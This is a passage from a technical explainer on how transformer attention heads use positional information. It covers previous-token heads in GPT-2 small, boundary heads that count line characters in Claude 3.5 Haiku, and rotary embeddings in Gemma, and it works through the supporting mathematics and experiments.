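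To see the position information that later layers receive, Yedidia gave the model a single token repeated 1,024 times, so any difference between the vectors at two positions had to come from position. The vectors at a middle layer, after he subtracted their mean, were almost the same whichever token he used. They also form a helix. It lies in nearly the same three dimensions as the original one, at angles of 8 to 10 degrees, but it is a different curve. A head in layer 2 or 3 that relied on the original helix would get the positions wrong.

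*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) independently supports part of this. It examines why heads in GPT-2 small attend so strongly to the first token. In each layer, a feed-forward network follows the attention heads and transforms each token's vector separately. The researchers exchanged position signals between the first two positions after the first layer's feed-forward network. Attention to the first position stayed at 99 per cent of its normal level when they exchanged the original position vectors, but fell to 6 per cent when they exchanged the versions transformed by the feed-forward network. Later layers therefore depend on a processed version of position, at least for this behaviour.

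Yedidia's experiment concerns the first token, not previous-token heads. It also points to a different source, attention. A feed-forward network works on one token at a time, so it can't separate two positions whose vectors Yedidia had made equal. Only attention can, because it brings in information from other tokens.

### A slope, a mask and a penalty

To find out how L2H2 uses the mid-network vectors, Yedidia plotted the head's scores before the causal mask was applied. Near the current token, scores rise towards later positions and keep rising into the text that the mask hides, so they have no peak at offset 1. The current token is an exception and scores lower than its neighbours. Once the mask removes the later tokens, the previous token has the highest remaining score.

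How steep must the slope be? Suppose the score rises by $s$ with each position and the penalty removes the current token completely. The weights of the earlier tokens before normalisation are then $1, e^{-s}, e^{-2s}, \dots$, starting from the previous token. In a long text they add up to $1/(1 - e^{-s})$, so the token at offset $m$ receives

$$a(m) = (1 - e^{-s})\, e^{-s(m-1)}.$$

The previous token's share is $1 - e^{-s}$.

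| Rise per position, $s$ | Previous token | Two back | Three back | All earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% | 8% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 24% | 14% | 22% |
| 1.10 | 67% | 22% | 7% | 4% |
| 2 | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% | almost none |

According to Yedidia, heads such as L2H2 and L3H3 give the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens together, or two thirds of the total. This requires a slope of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. However, he ranked the heads by comparing their average attention at offset 1 with their next-highest average. If the factor of two refers to that comparison, the slope is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and the previous token gets only half the attention. The same slope works throughout the text. With $s = 1.10$, the previous token's share differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point between positions 7 and 700.

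The penalty must exceed $s$ for the previous token to get more attention than the current one, but it doesn't have to exclude the current token completely. If the penalty is exactly $2s$, the current token and the token two back get equal attention. With $s = 1.10$, each gets 18 per cent and the previous token gets 55 per cent.

The tie matters for interpreting the two-layer model, whose previous-token head also had roughly equal scores at offsets 0 and 2. A steep slope with the right penalty could produce the same visible pattern as a rotation. The look-back-two head is better evidence for direct matching, because a slope and a penalty on the current token alone always put the peak at offset 1. To move the peak to offset 2, the penalty would also have to apply to the previous token.

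### Why a slope is easier to read than a peak

On a circle, a head that matches positions directly uses a query that points at the target, where the score is nearly flat. Yedidia observed that L2H2 does something closer to taking the dot product with a tangent to the helix, the direction in which the curve is moving at the current position. In a single plane, this amounts to a quarter turn of the query:

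$$\cos\big(\omega(j-i) - \tfrac{\pi}{2}\big) = \sin\big(\omega(j-i)\big).$$

The score is zero at the current position and changes fastest there.

Suppose again that the helix makes ten turns over 1,024 positions, or 0.061 radians per token. With a weight of 1, direct matching separates the target from its neighbour by 0.0019, while the tangent separates them by 0.061, about 33 times as much. The tangent therefore needs a weight of 18 to produce a slope of 1.10, while direct matching needs a weight of 584 to give the target the same lead.

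A larger weight can't make up for this difference if other information interferes. Yedidia noted that token content and other outputs of the network leak into the directions that carry position. Increasing the weight multiplies this leakage along with the signal, so a head benefits more from a better ratio of signal to leakage. The tangent method also helps when position vectors differ in length. If a neighbour's vector is 5 per cent too long, its score under direct matching rises by 0.05, far more than the gap of 0.0019. Under the tangent method, the same error changes the neighbour's score by only 0.003 because that score is already close to zero.

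A sine wave alone would score some distant tokens above nearby ones. If the wave makes ten turns over the text, the score falls until 26 tokens back and then rises, reaching 1 at 77 tokens back, compared with 0 for the current token. A head therefore needs something else to keep the scores of distant tokens low, such as a slower wave, the lengthwise coordinate of the helix, or a query-bias term like the one Kamoda and colleagues found in the first layer. The plots of L2H2 don't show which of these it uses.

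Fast waves with a negative sign could lower the current token's score using position alone. In Yedidia's explanation, which involves content, the head attends less to tokens whose vectors match the current token's. The current token normally matches itself better than any other visible token does, so it usually receives the largest penalty. If the previous token is the same word, it is penalized too. Previous-token heads do have trouble with immediate repetitions, and Yedidia saw a blip in L4H11's pattern at one. If the penalty removed both copies, a head with a slope of 1.10 would give two thirds of its attention to the token two back.

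A penalty based on position alone would not cause the errors on repeated tokens, so these errors support his explanation, although they are only observational evidence. They also mean that these heads' attention depends partly on content.

Yedidia tested the slope's causal role with a second averaging experiment, in which he averaged the mid-network position vectors in groups of ten immediately before L2H2. This badly degraded the head's attention pattern, as expected if the head needs a small rise in score from each position to the next. Averaging the original vectors had left the early heads' patterns intact because the first layers could restore the differences. They can't do so when the vectors are averaged just before the head uses them.

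### How L4H11 gets a sharp pattern

By a loose standard, 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are previous-token heads, since their average attention is highest at offset 1. L4H11 stands out among them by giving the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as everything else, and its scores have a peak at offset 1 before the mask is applied. Its attention pattern barely changed when Yedidia averaged the mid-network position vectors just before this head, so L4H11 does not find the previous token by comparing fine position signals.

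Yedidia concluded that L4H11 combines the outputs of earlier, less precise heads. He named six whose scores dip at the current token: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. To test whether L4H11 depends on earlier layers, he left the position embeddings intact but prevented every fifth position from attending to the token before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's pattern, so L4H11 needs information that earlier heads bring from the previous token. The test doesn't show which heads bring it, because layers 0 to 3 contain both the heads with broad kernels and the six previous-token heads.

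The tokens' content most likely carries this information. In "the cat sat", suppose an early head at "sat" gives two thirds of its attention to "cat" and two ninths to "the". It then adds a strong trace of "cat" and a weaker trace of "the" to the vector of "sat". L4H11 can form its query from these traces and compare it with each earlier token's own content. If its score is the strength of the matching trace times a weight, "cat" leads "the" by four ninths of that weight. A weight of about 10 gives a lead of 4.6, which means "cat" gets a hundred times as much attention as "the".

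Using several early heads should help further, because their errors will partly cancel. But a second "cat" earlier in the text would match the trace equally well, unless a slope or some other preference favoured the nearer one. This calculation is an illustration, and what the six heads write for L4H11 to read is still unknown.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) instead argues that previous-token heads in models with absolute embeddings match adjacent position vectors, an almost symmetric operation. The argument rests partly on L4H11's weights, whose eigenvalues resemble those of heads that compare content. But a head that does compare content should have similar eigenvalues too. Yedidia's averaging experiments are a more direct test, and in them L4H11's pattern persisted when position was blurred both at the input and just before the head. Li's account may fit other heads and models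 better.

Li also removed the antisymmetric part of the query–key map from one head at a time. Removing it from L4H11 made that head work less well and raised the model's loss on copying repeated sequences by about half. An effect of this size is consistent with a score that peaks sharply one token back. The remaining symmetric part gives each offset the average of its original score and the score at the same distance in the opposite direction. The peak therefore splits into two of half the height, one token back and one token ahead, and the causal mask removes the one ahead. The head still favours the previous token, but its lead in score over other tokens is halved. A lead of 4.6 would fall to 2.3, which would reduce the ratio of attention from 100 to 10.

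A slope coming from the query–key map would disappear completely under the same operation, because the rise in one direction cancels the fall in the other. In Li's experiment, none of Yedidia's six early heads was among the five that damaged copying most when altered. This may be because Li changed one head at a time, leaving the others to supply the same information. Any part of the slope that comes from the query bias would also have survived the operation.

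Yedidia's last experiment suggests similar redundancy. In a prompt where "turtle" had followed "ninja", GPT-2 small predicted "turtle" after a later "ninja" with 99 per cent probability. Yedidia redirected L4H11's attention so that the head would copy information about "ninja" to "pirate" instead of "turtle", and doubled the head's output. The model then predicted "pirate" with 65 per cent probability and "turtle" with 26 per cent. Without the doubling, the prediction barely changed. L4H11's output can therefore control what the model copies, but at normal strength other heads seem to compensate for the redirected attention.

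*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) reports a compatible result from the weights of GPT-2 small. Among earlier heads, L4H11 has the output that aligns best with what each of the model's five induction heads reads when it forms its keys. The same was true of the three induction heads in Li's study. Wang also removed the two main directions of variation in the position vectors from every layer and measured how much worse models became at copying random sequences. GPT-2 small lost 31 per cent of its benefit from repetition, but the medium and large versions lost only about 2 per cent. Copying in the larger models therefore depends little on these two directions, although the experiment left the third direction of the helix and all smaller ones in place. Wang did not test the effect on previous-token heads separately.

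### Why the first layer is different

The two methods can coexist because heads in different layers have different information available. First-layer heads have no earlier heads to add position information, so those that need it have to use the original position vectors. After posting the attention patterns of all 144 heads, Yedidia remarked that averaging these vectors made little difference to most heads but mattered for L0H4 and L0H7, though he said he hadn't looked carefully. Both heads are among the three first-layer heads with local kernels.

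Wang's results are compatible with this, although they seem to contradict it. In GPT-2 small, the weights of heads in layers 1 and 2 align with the position vectors more closely than chance, while those of almost all other heads, including the ones in layer 0, align less closely. But the measure reflects the share of a head's total weight devoted to position, so a head that uses most of its weight to compare content, as head 7 does when it joins parts of words, can score below chance and still depend on position. Wang points out that the measure shows which connections the weights permit, not how much the model uses them. Yedidia's averaging experiment is better evidence on this point, although he examined the layer 0 heads only briefly.

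Depth also helps explain why the two-layer model differs from GPT-2 small. In the two-layer model, an induction head in the second layer can get information about the previous token only from a first-layer head, which has to work from the original position vectors. Any imprecision in that head passes straight to the induction head. GPT-2 small's main induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, so several earlier layers can refine position first. Its kernels, estimated from keys averaged over about 500 passages of web text, fit this order. Broad kernels are common in layer 1 and local ones in layers 2 and 3, and L4H11 follows in layer 4.

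## Heads that compare two stored quantities at a chosen difference

Attention heads can compare quantities that a model computes from the text, as well as token positions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports heads that do this in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text has a fixed line width, the model should predict a newline token if the next word will not fit on the current line. This prediction requires the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word.

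Tokens don't come with character counts, so heads in the first layer estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last newline, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. The five most important of these heads predict the true count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 0.97. The average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. In the three main dimensions, the curve resembles a helix, much like GPT-2's position vectors. Each newline token's vector holds a similar count, the width of the line it ends.

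### How a boundary head works

Gurnee and colleagues call the heads that compare these two quantities boundary heads. A boundary head works in four steps:

1. The current token's vector contains the character count $i$, and $W_Q$ turns it into a query.
2. The vector of an earlier newline contains the line width $k$, and $W_K$ turns it into a key.
3. The two sets of weights bring both curves into the same space, where the query for count $i$ points in the same direction as the key for a slightly larger width, $i + \varepsilon$.
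4. When the count comes within about $\varepsilon$ characters of the line width, the head attends strongly to the newline. Its output then changes, and later layers can use the change to detect that the line is nearly full.

A simplified version with one plane for each quantity shows why the same weights work for every line width. Suppose the count is a point at angle $\omega i$ in one plane and the width is a point at angle $\omega k$ in another. If $W_Q$ reads the first plane and turns it forward by $\omega\varepsilon$, while $W_K$ reads the second plane without turning it, the score is

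$$s = \cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big).$$

This is the earlier formula with a line width in place of one of the positions. The score depends only on $k - i$, the number of characters remaining. With $\varepsilon = 5$, it peaks at character 45 of a 50-character line and at character 95 of a 100-character line. But the newline can be any number of tokens back, so a boundary head is not a fixed-offset head. As with token positions, the score would have no peak if the count were stored along a straight line.

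To check the alignment in the real weights, Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 150 counts and each of the 150 widths. A probe is a linear classifier that detects one value, and its weight vector approximates the direction in which the model represents that value. Before the head's weights act on them, the count and width directions are most similar when the two numbers are equal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 (an angle of about 76 degrees). After multiplication by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the highest cosine similarity is close to 1 and occurs where the width is slightly larger than the count.

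Gurnee and colleagues repeated the calculation with a random head in the same layer and found almost no structure. The alignment is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of projecting the two curves into the few dimensions of queries and keys, although they tested only one random head.

The cosines also rise again at larger differences, as they do in a kernel made from only a few waves. These secondary peaks are lower than the main one, and the softmax further reduces their effect.

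### Why the model needs several boundary heads

A single peak doesn't identify the number of characters remaining, because the score takes the same values on both sides of the peak. Gurnee and colleagues describe a boundary head whose outputs are similar with 5 and 17 characters remaining. If its response were symmetric, the peak would be halfway between, at 11. This fits the head's measured output, which changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and between 15 and 20.

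A second head with a different $\varepsilon$ can separate the two cases. Suppose each character turns the curve by 6 degrees. A head that peaks at 11 characters remaining scores 0.81 at both 5 and 17. A head that peaks at 5 scores 1 at 5 and 0.31 at 17. The two scores together distinguish the cases, although neither head measures the distance by itself.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has several boundary heads in the same layer, with peaks at different distances from the end of the line. In the example Gurnee and colleagues analysed, the second head's output changes most between 10 and 20 characters remaining, and the third's between 5 and 15. Together, the three heads cover the range from 0 to 20. Similar sets of about three heads occur in several layers.

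As with the tangent method in GPT-2, each head's response is most informative where it is steep. A boundary head's response is flat near its peak, so neighbouring heads can supply the precision it lacks there.

Several heads together can also produce a curved output. As the line fills up, a boundary head's output changes mainly because the head attends more or less to the newline, so the output moves back and forth along a nearly straight line. The sum of three such outputs, each changing at different distances, traces a curve in two dimensions on which the possible numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Gurnee and colleagues say that after finding the first boundary head, they correctly predicted that producing this curvature would require others.

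To test whether the model uses this two-dimensional signal, the researchers removed it and measured the effect on prediction. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. In a second experiment, they used a text with 50-character lines and stopped 42 characters into a line, leaving 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 characters with its space and full stop, so the correct prediction is a newline. When they subtracted the average vector for the true number of remaining characters and added the average for another number, the model's prediction of a newline changed accordingly.

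They also substituted the character count itself in three early layers. Changing only its six-dimensional part was enough to alter where the model broke the line. These experiments changed the information entering and leaving the boundary heads, and they are good evidence that the model uses both. But they left the heads' query–key maps unchanged, so they don't test the proposed alignment directly. Besides the cosines, the best evidence for the alignment is that each head's measured attention to the newline peaks at a different distance from the end of the line, as predicted from the weights.

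### Is it really a rotation?

Gurnee and colleagues write that the query–key map "rotates" one curve to align it with the other, though they more often call this twisting. There is a mathematical reason to expect something like a rotation. Suppose the similarity between two counts depends only on their difference, and the counts form a closed circle. The best representation in a few dimensions then keeps the few strongest waves, as the researchers show in an appendix. Moving every count forward by the same amount rotates this representation, as it does with sinusoidal position vectors.

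This is only an approximation for real line counts, which have a beginning and an end. The model also represents large counts less precisely than small ones. If, in an extreme case, the angle grew with the logarithm of the count, a rotation that paired a count of 40 with a width of 44 would also pair 100 with 110. The head would then react 4 characters before the end of a 44-character line but 10 before the end of a 110-character line. The researchers report an average difference for each head, so it is unclear how much the difference varies with line width.

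High cosine similarities don't prove that the map is a rotation either, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. Suppose $W_Q$ rotates the counts forward by the correct angle and then doubles their first coordinate, while $W_K$ doubles the first coordinate of the widths. The query for every count is identical to the key for the matching width, so their cosine similarity is 1. But the query–key map includes a factor of 4 along one axis, so the score of a matching pair varies between 1 and 4 depending on the line width.

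Stretching can also move the peak. In this example, if the width is at an angle of 45 degrees, the score is highest for a count that $W_Q$ turns to 14 degrees, rather than 45, before stretching it. If the curve makes one full turn over 150 characters, the peak is about 13 characters from where the cosines would put it. The measured attention curves make such a large distortion unlikely in Haiku's boundary heads, but a smaller one is possible. The evidence therefore supports alignment at a roughly constant difference, but does not show that the map preserves lengths and angles.

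### What researchers have found in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the analysis on the same model. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar geometry in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They studied four quantities: the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, the position of a cell in a table, and the size of a number. For each value of a quantity, they averaged the model's vectors and multiplied the averages by each head's query weights. They then calculated a twist score,

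$$\text{twist} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}(d_{\text{before}}, d_{\text{after}}),$$

where the two lists contain the distances between all pairs of values before and after the multiplication. The table gives the highest score of any head.

| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| Indentation | 0.214 | 0.331 | 0.803 |
| Table row | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.237 |
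| Size of number | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.724 |

Bassi and Tomar say Qwen's twisting is 4 to 10 times stronger than Gemma's for indentation and number size. By their own scores, it is only 2.4 to 3.8 times stronger for indentation and 2.5 to 3.4 times stronger for number size.

The score also probably doesn't measure what boundary heads do. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so a head that rotated the curve perfectly would have a twist score of zero. A high score means the query weights stretch or flatten the curve. The calculation also leaves out the keys, so it can't show whether a head compares two quantities or at what difference.

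Bassi and Tomar checked whether the values stayed in order along the main direction of the transformed curve, to separate orderly from disorderly twisting. For indentation, Qwen's strongly twisting heads had rank correlations of at least 0.77, compared with at most 0.23 for number size. This is suggestive, but their data has only six indentation levels, and about one in ten random orderings of six values would reach 0.77 in either direction. A single head at that level is therefore weak evidence.

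The curves differ from the one in Haiku. For bracket depth, a single direction accounts for over 90 per cent of the variance between the averages, so the curve is close to a straight line, whereas Haiku's curve needs six dimensions to account for 95 per cent. Bassi and Tomar nevertheless regard the bracket result as a replication of the counting curve. In Gemma-2-2B, depths from 2 to 10 also have nearly identical directions, and only depth 0 is clearly separate. A head could use this code to detect whether a token is inside brackets, but could not easily use it to pick out a depth exactly one level higher. Indentation needs two or three dimensions and looks more promising for that purpose.

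Bassi and Tomar also replaced a token's components along the three main directions for each quantity with those of a token that had a different value. For indentation in Qwen3-4B, this reduced a probe's accuracy from 90 to 38 per cent, while replacing components along random directions had almost no effect. They point out that this shows where the information is concentrated, but not whether the model's predictions depend on it.

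In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) stayed closer to the original task. They wrapped 1,000 web documents into 150-character lines and tested several model families. At the end of a line, the top prediction of Gemma-2 models contained a newline 71 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 20 per cent for GPT-2 models. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since Pythia-410m reached 64 per cent and the much larger GPT-2-XL only 20. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matters more.

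They found a smooth counting curve in the models that did well. In Llama-3.1-8B, three dimensions capture 97 per cent of the variance between the averages for different counts. In the two main dimensions, the angle moves in the same direction at 99 per cent of steps, by about 1.9 degrees per character on average, according to the web version of the work, published by T-Tech. The angle covers roughly four fifths of a turn over a whole line, so the main wave is slow and separates neighbouring counts only slightly.

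These experiments reproduce the curve but do not examine boundary heads. Because all the lines had the same width, they also couldn't show how a head aligns counts with different widths. An earlier page, HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), announces a partial reproduction in Llama-3.1-8B but is unfinished and includes no test of attention heads. Sinii and Balagansky's work links to the account that hosts it, so it is probably an earlier stage of the same project. The evidence that boundary heads align counts at a chosen difference therefore still comes from the original study of one model.

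### Measuring a distance instead of selecting one

GPT-2 may also be able to measure how far apart two copies of a token are. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* describes three first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that attend to earlier copies of the current token. L0H1 and L0H10 attend more to nearby copies, while L0H5 attends about equally to copies at almost any distance. This may explain why position alone failed to predict L0H1's attention in Kamoda and colleagues' study.

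Suppose a word occurs at positions 200 and 500 and nowhere else. At position 500, L0H5 gives half its attention to each copy. Apart from a scaling factor, the positional part of what it reads is

$$\frac{p_{200} + p_{500}}{2} = p_{500} + \frac{p_{200} - p_{500}}{2}.$$

Without the earlier copy, it would be just $p_{500}$. The repetition therefore adds half the difference between the two position vectors, and the head's other weights pass this difference to the feed-forward network.

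Neuron 1168 in that network responds to the result. L0H5's contribution to the neuron falls roughly linearly as the position increases, and other heads cancel most of this slope for words that occur only once. The remaining effect is an increase proportional to the average distance of the copies, about 1.0 for an average of 100 tokens. The neuron tends to respond to words that recur about once a paragraph. This account is based on the weights and a few examples, and the post leaves open whether later layers use the neuron.

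A single straight-line response is too coarse for short distances. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* proposes a more precise method, which uses pairs of neurons. Let $f(t)$ be the position vector at position $t$. One head writes $f(a)$ and another writes $-f(b)$, so together they write the difference between two positions. If both are near a reference point $s$ on the curve, then

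$$f(a) - f(b) \approx (a - b)\, f'(s),$$

where $f'(s)$ is the tangent to the curve at $s$. Taking the dot product with a vector $v_s$ for which $v_s \cdot f'(s) = 1$ gives approximately $a - b$.

The tangent points in different directions at different places, so the network also has to know which $v_s$ to use. The proposed solution is to place reference points along the curve and give each one two neurons. One way to write their outputs is

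$$n_\pm = \max\big(0,\; g_s \pm c\, v_s \cdot (f(a) - f(b))\big),$$

where $c$ is a small constant and $g_s$ is positive only when the current position is near $s$. Far from $s$, both neurons are off. Near $s$, both are on, and subtracting one output from the other cancels $g_s$ and leaves about $2c(a-b)$. Any noise in $g_s$ cancels too, which is why the post compares the mechanism to the twisted pairs of wires in communication cables.

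The distances must be short compared with the curve's bends. If the curve circles ten times over 1,024 positions, measuring along the tangent at the current position would give 4.9 for a distance of 5 tokens, 15.3 for 20 and 10.3 for 40. The post presents the mechanism as a simplified version of something GPT-2 appears to do, but includes no measurements of the neuron pairs. The measurements for L0H5 and neuron 1168 make the first step plausible because they show how attention to a repeated token can introduce a difference between position vectors.

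A fixed-offset head selects a token at a built-in distance. Here the repeated word determines where the head attends, which in turn determines the distance. Boundary heads combine the two approaches, because each head has a preferred difference and several heads together estimate the number of characters remaining.

A neuron only adds up its inputs before applying its threshold and cannot directly multiply a position by a difference, which is why the paired neurons need many reference points. An attention score multiplies two vectors, so one query–key map can work along the whole curve.

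## How rotary embeddings turn a fixed angle into a fixed distance

With absolute embeddings, a head that matches positions has to learn the rotation from one position to another. Rotary embeddings build a rotation into every head, so a head that looks a fixed distance back only has to learn one angle for each plane.

### Two rotations that leave only the distance

RoPE adds nothing to the token vectors. It acts inside the head, after $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have produced the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$. It splits both into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns the point by the token's position multiplied by the plane's frequency. In a plane of frequency $\omega$, the query turns by $\omega i$ and the key by $\omega j$, and their dot product becomes

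$$\big(R(\omega i)\,q_i\big)^\top \big(R(\omega j)\,k_j\big) = q_i^\top R(-\omega i)\,R(\omega j)\,k_j = q_i^\top R\big(\omega(j-i)\big)\,k_j .$$

Transposing a rotation matrix reverses its direction, and successive rotations add their angles, so the two positions combine into their difference.

Let $\varphi$ be the angle from the query to the key before RoPE turns them. The plane then contributes

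$$|q_i|\,|k_j|\cos\big(\omega(i-j)-\varphi\big)$$

to the score. A scaled rotation acting on sinusoidal position vectors gives a score of the same form. In that case the weights had to satisfy two conditions to remove the terms in $i+j$, whereas with RoPE those terms never arise, whatever the weights are. Absolute position can still enter indirectly, if an earlier layer has written it into the token vectors.

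For a head with $d$ dimensions, the frequencies are

$$\omega_f = b^{-2(f-1)/d}, \qquad f = 1, \dots, d/2,$$

where the base $b$ is usually 10,000. They run from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. Heads in Gemma 7B have 256 dimensions and therefore 128 planes, each about 7 per cent slower than the one before, and about half of them turn by less than a hundredth of a radian per token. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, which makes the slow planes slower still but leaves the fastest at 1 radian.

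### A head made from two constant vectors

Suppose that every key is the same vector $c$, and that every query is $c$ turned back by $r$ steps. In plane $f$ the query is then $R(-r\omega_f)\,c_f$, where $c_f$ is the part of $c$ in that plane, and the whole score is

$$\sum_f |c_f|^2 \cos\big(\omega_f(i-j-r)\big).$$

All the cosines peak at offset $r$. The resulting positional kernel is the same one that a one-matrix rotation produces from sinusoidal embeddings, with $|c_f|^2$ as the weight of each wave. But here the head stores the offset as a phase of $r\omega_f$ between two constant vectors.

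For example, in a single plane with $\omega = 1$, $r = 1$ and $c = (2, 0)$, the query is $(1.08, -1.68)$, which points one radian behind the key. At position 7, RoPE turns the query by 7 radians, to an angle of 6 radians. The key at position 6 is also at that angle, so the two coincide and score 4. The keys at positions 5 and 7 are each one radian away and score 2.16.

A 64-dimensional rotary head has the same 32 frequencies as the widest kernel above, so a weight of 4.9 on each wave again gives the previous token 99 per cent of the attention. Because attention scores are divided by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, each $c_f$ must have a length of about 6.3 to produce this weight.

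### Where the constant vectors can come from

Real queries and keys vary with the token. We can write each as an average over tokens plus a remainder, $q_i = m_Q + \tilde q_i$ and $k_j = m_K + \tilde k_j$. With $R_{j-i}$ for the rotations in all the planes together, the score is

$$m_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, m_K + m_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, \tilde k_j + \tilde q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, m_K + \tilde q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, \tilde k_j .$$

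Only the first term does not depend on the tokens. If the two remainders are unrelated, the other three terms average to zero over many texts, and the first is the head's positional kernel. A fixed-offset head therefore needs queries and keys with a sizeable constant part, and that part must score the target far enough above other positions that the other three terms rarely change which position scores highest.

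A model with query and key biases, such as GPT-2, can use them to set $m_Q$ and $m_K$ directly. Without biases, a head can use any direction that all the token vectors share. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives every token vector a 1 in its first coordinate. If the first column of $W_K$ is $c$ and the other columns are zero, every key equals $c$. Trained token vectors don't need a dedicated coordinate, because a non-zero average over the vocabulary would serve the same purpose.

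Layer normalisation gives the keys different lengths, as it does with position vectors, but it does not change the direction of their shared component, so the phase is preserved.

In small trained models, queries and keys can develop large constant parts. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) trained models with rotary embeddings on an artificial task that requires attention at a fixed offset. The average vector accounted for 72 to 86 per cent of the mean squared length of queries and keys, against a baseline of 1.6 per cent. But these models had vocabularies of only 10 to 40 tokens, and a head in a language model must suppress far more variation.

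### How sharp the peak can be

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, used the constant-vector construction to prove that for any non-zero query and any distance, some key makes attention highest at that distance, provided that every position has this same key. They used the same construction to prove that for any maximum length $N$ and any small error $\varepsilon$, a rotary head can give the previous token more than $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention at every position up to $N$ except the first. A head can attend to the current token just as sharply.

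The proof lengthens the constant vectors, which multiplies every difference between scores, so the target's share approaches 1 as long as no other token ties with it. Exact ties can't occur because the distance between two tokens never rotates a plane by a whole number of full circles. (The frequencies are algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, and $\pi$ is not.) Although the theorem uses the words "can learn", it establishes only that suitable weights exist. It also assumes that the queries and keys don't depend on the tokens at all, and the length they need depends on $N$ and $\varepsilon$.

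Chen and colleagues work out how large the weights must be. They study models that predict sequences of numbers generated by a fixed rule, such as adding the last two. To check a candidate rule against the numbers so far, a model has to fetch the value one place back, two places back, and so on. In their construction, each head does this with the fastest plane alone and scores $\beta\cos(i-j-r)$ after the usual division. They define

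$$\Delta_N = \min_{1 \le u \le N} (1 - \cos u),$$

which is the smallest gap, at $\beta = 1$, between the target and any token up to $N$ places from it. Every other token therefore scores at least $\beta\Delta_N$ less than the target and gets at most $e^{-\beta\Delta_N}$ times as much attention. Since there are fewer than $N$ others, the target's share is at least

$$1 - N e^{-\beta\Delta_N}.$$

With $N = 10$, the token that scores closest to the target is six places away from it, so the gap between their scores is $\Delta_{10} = 1 - \cos 6 = 0.0398$. A 99 per cent guarantee requires $10\,e^{-0.0398\beta} = 0.01$, or $\beta \approx 173$. With $N = 100$, the near-repeat at 44 places reduces the gap to 0.000157, and the same guarantee requires $\beta \approx 58{,}800$.

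The bound is conservative because it treats every other token as the closest rival. For a previous-token head with 10 tokens visible, only one token is that close, and a weight of 115 is enough. With 100 tokens visible, the head needs a weight of about 29,000. A single plane is therefore enough to prove that such a head can exist, but it is a poor design for long texts.

Even 99 per cent may be too little for some uses. In Chen and colleagues' task, where tokens stand for numbers from 0 to 126, the remaining 1 per cent can shift the value a head retrieves by up to 1.26, enough to confuse one number with the next.

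In trained models, the peak also weakens as sequences get longer. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* fits the target's attention in its small models with $1/(\alpha + c(L-1))$, where $L$ is the sequence length. A softmax gives this formula if each additional token adds, on average, $c$ times a fixed amount to the denominator. Wider models had a smaller $c$ because their kernels were sharper.

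### What a head can do without positional encoding

Barbero and colleagues also proved that a head with no positional encoding cannot produce either pattern. Their counterexample is a beginning-of-text marker followed by the same token twice. The two copies have identical keys, so the third position gives them equal attention, and neither can receive more than half.

As Barbero and colleagues acknowledge, this proof applies only to a head without help from earlier layers. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that a first layer can supply this information through the causal mask. They too use a shared coordinate to make all keys equal, so a head at position $t$ attends evenly to $t$ tokens. If only the marker contributes a 1 to the average, the head's output is $1/t$, and the feed-forward network can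 convert this into $t$. They then proved that heads in later layers can add to their scores a term that depends only on distance.

If the network writes $t^2$ as well as $t$, a later head can use the parabola code to attend to the previous token. The network would have to be very precise, since $1/700$ and $1/701$ differ by only about two millionths. Trained networks may use distance in a simpler way. When Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models without positional encoding, their attention patterns were most like those of models with T5's encoding, which adds a learned number to the score for each range of distances.

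The impossibility proof does cover first-layer heads, however, and Gemma 7B has previous-token attention in its first layer.

### Two heads in Gemma 7B's first layer

To see which planes Gemma's heads use, Barbero and colleagues measured the average lengths of the queries and keys in each plane over ten Shakespeare quotations. Heads 5 and 8 of the first layer stood out for using the fastest planes, especially in the keys. Head 5 attends to the current token, which corresponds to $r = 0$ in the constant-vector construction, and head 8 attends to the previous one, which corresponds to $r = 1$.

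The team then tested whether these heads align their queries and keys as the construction requires. A score can't exceed the product of the query's and key's lengths (divided by 16 in Gemma), and it reaches this limit only if the two vectors point in the same direction after RoPE has rotated them. For six of the tokens tested in head 5, the current token's score was 70 to 81 per cent of the limit. The percentages for head 8 are lower.

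| Position | Limit | Score for previous token | Score for current token | Previous token's score as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
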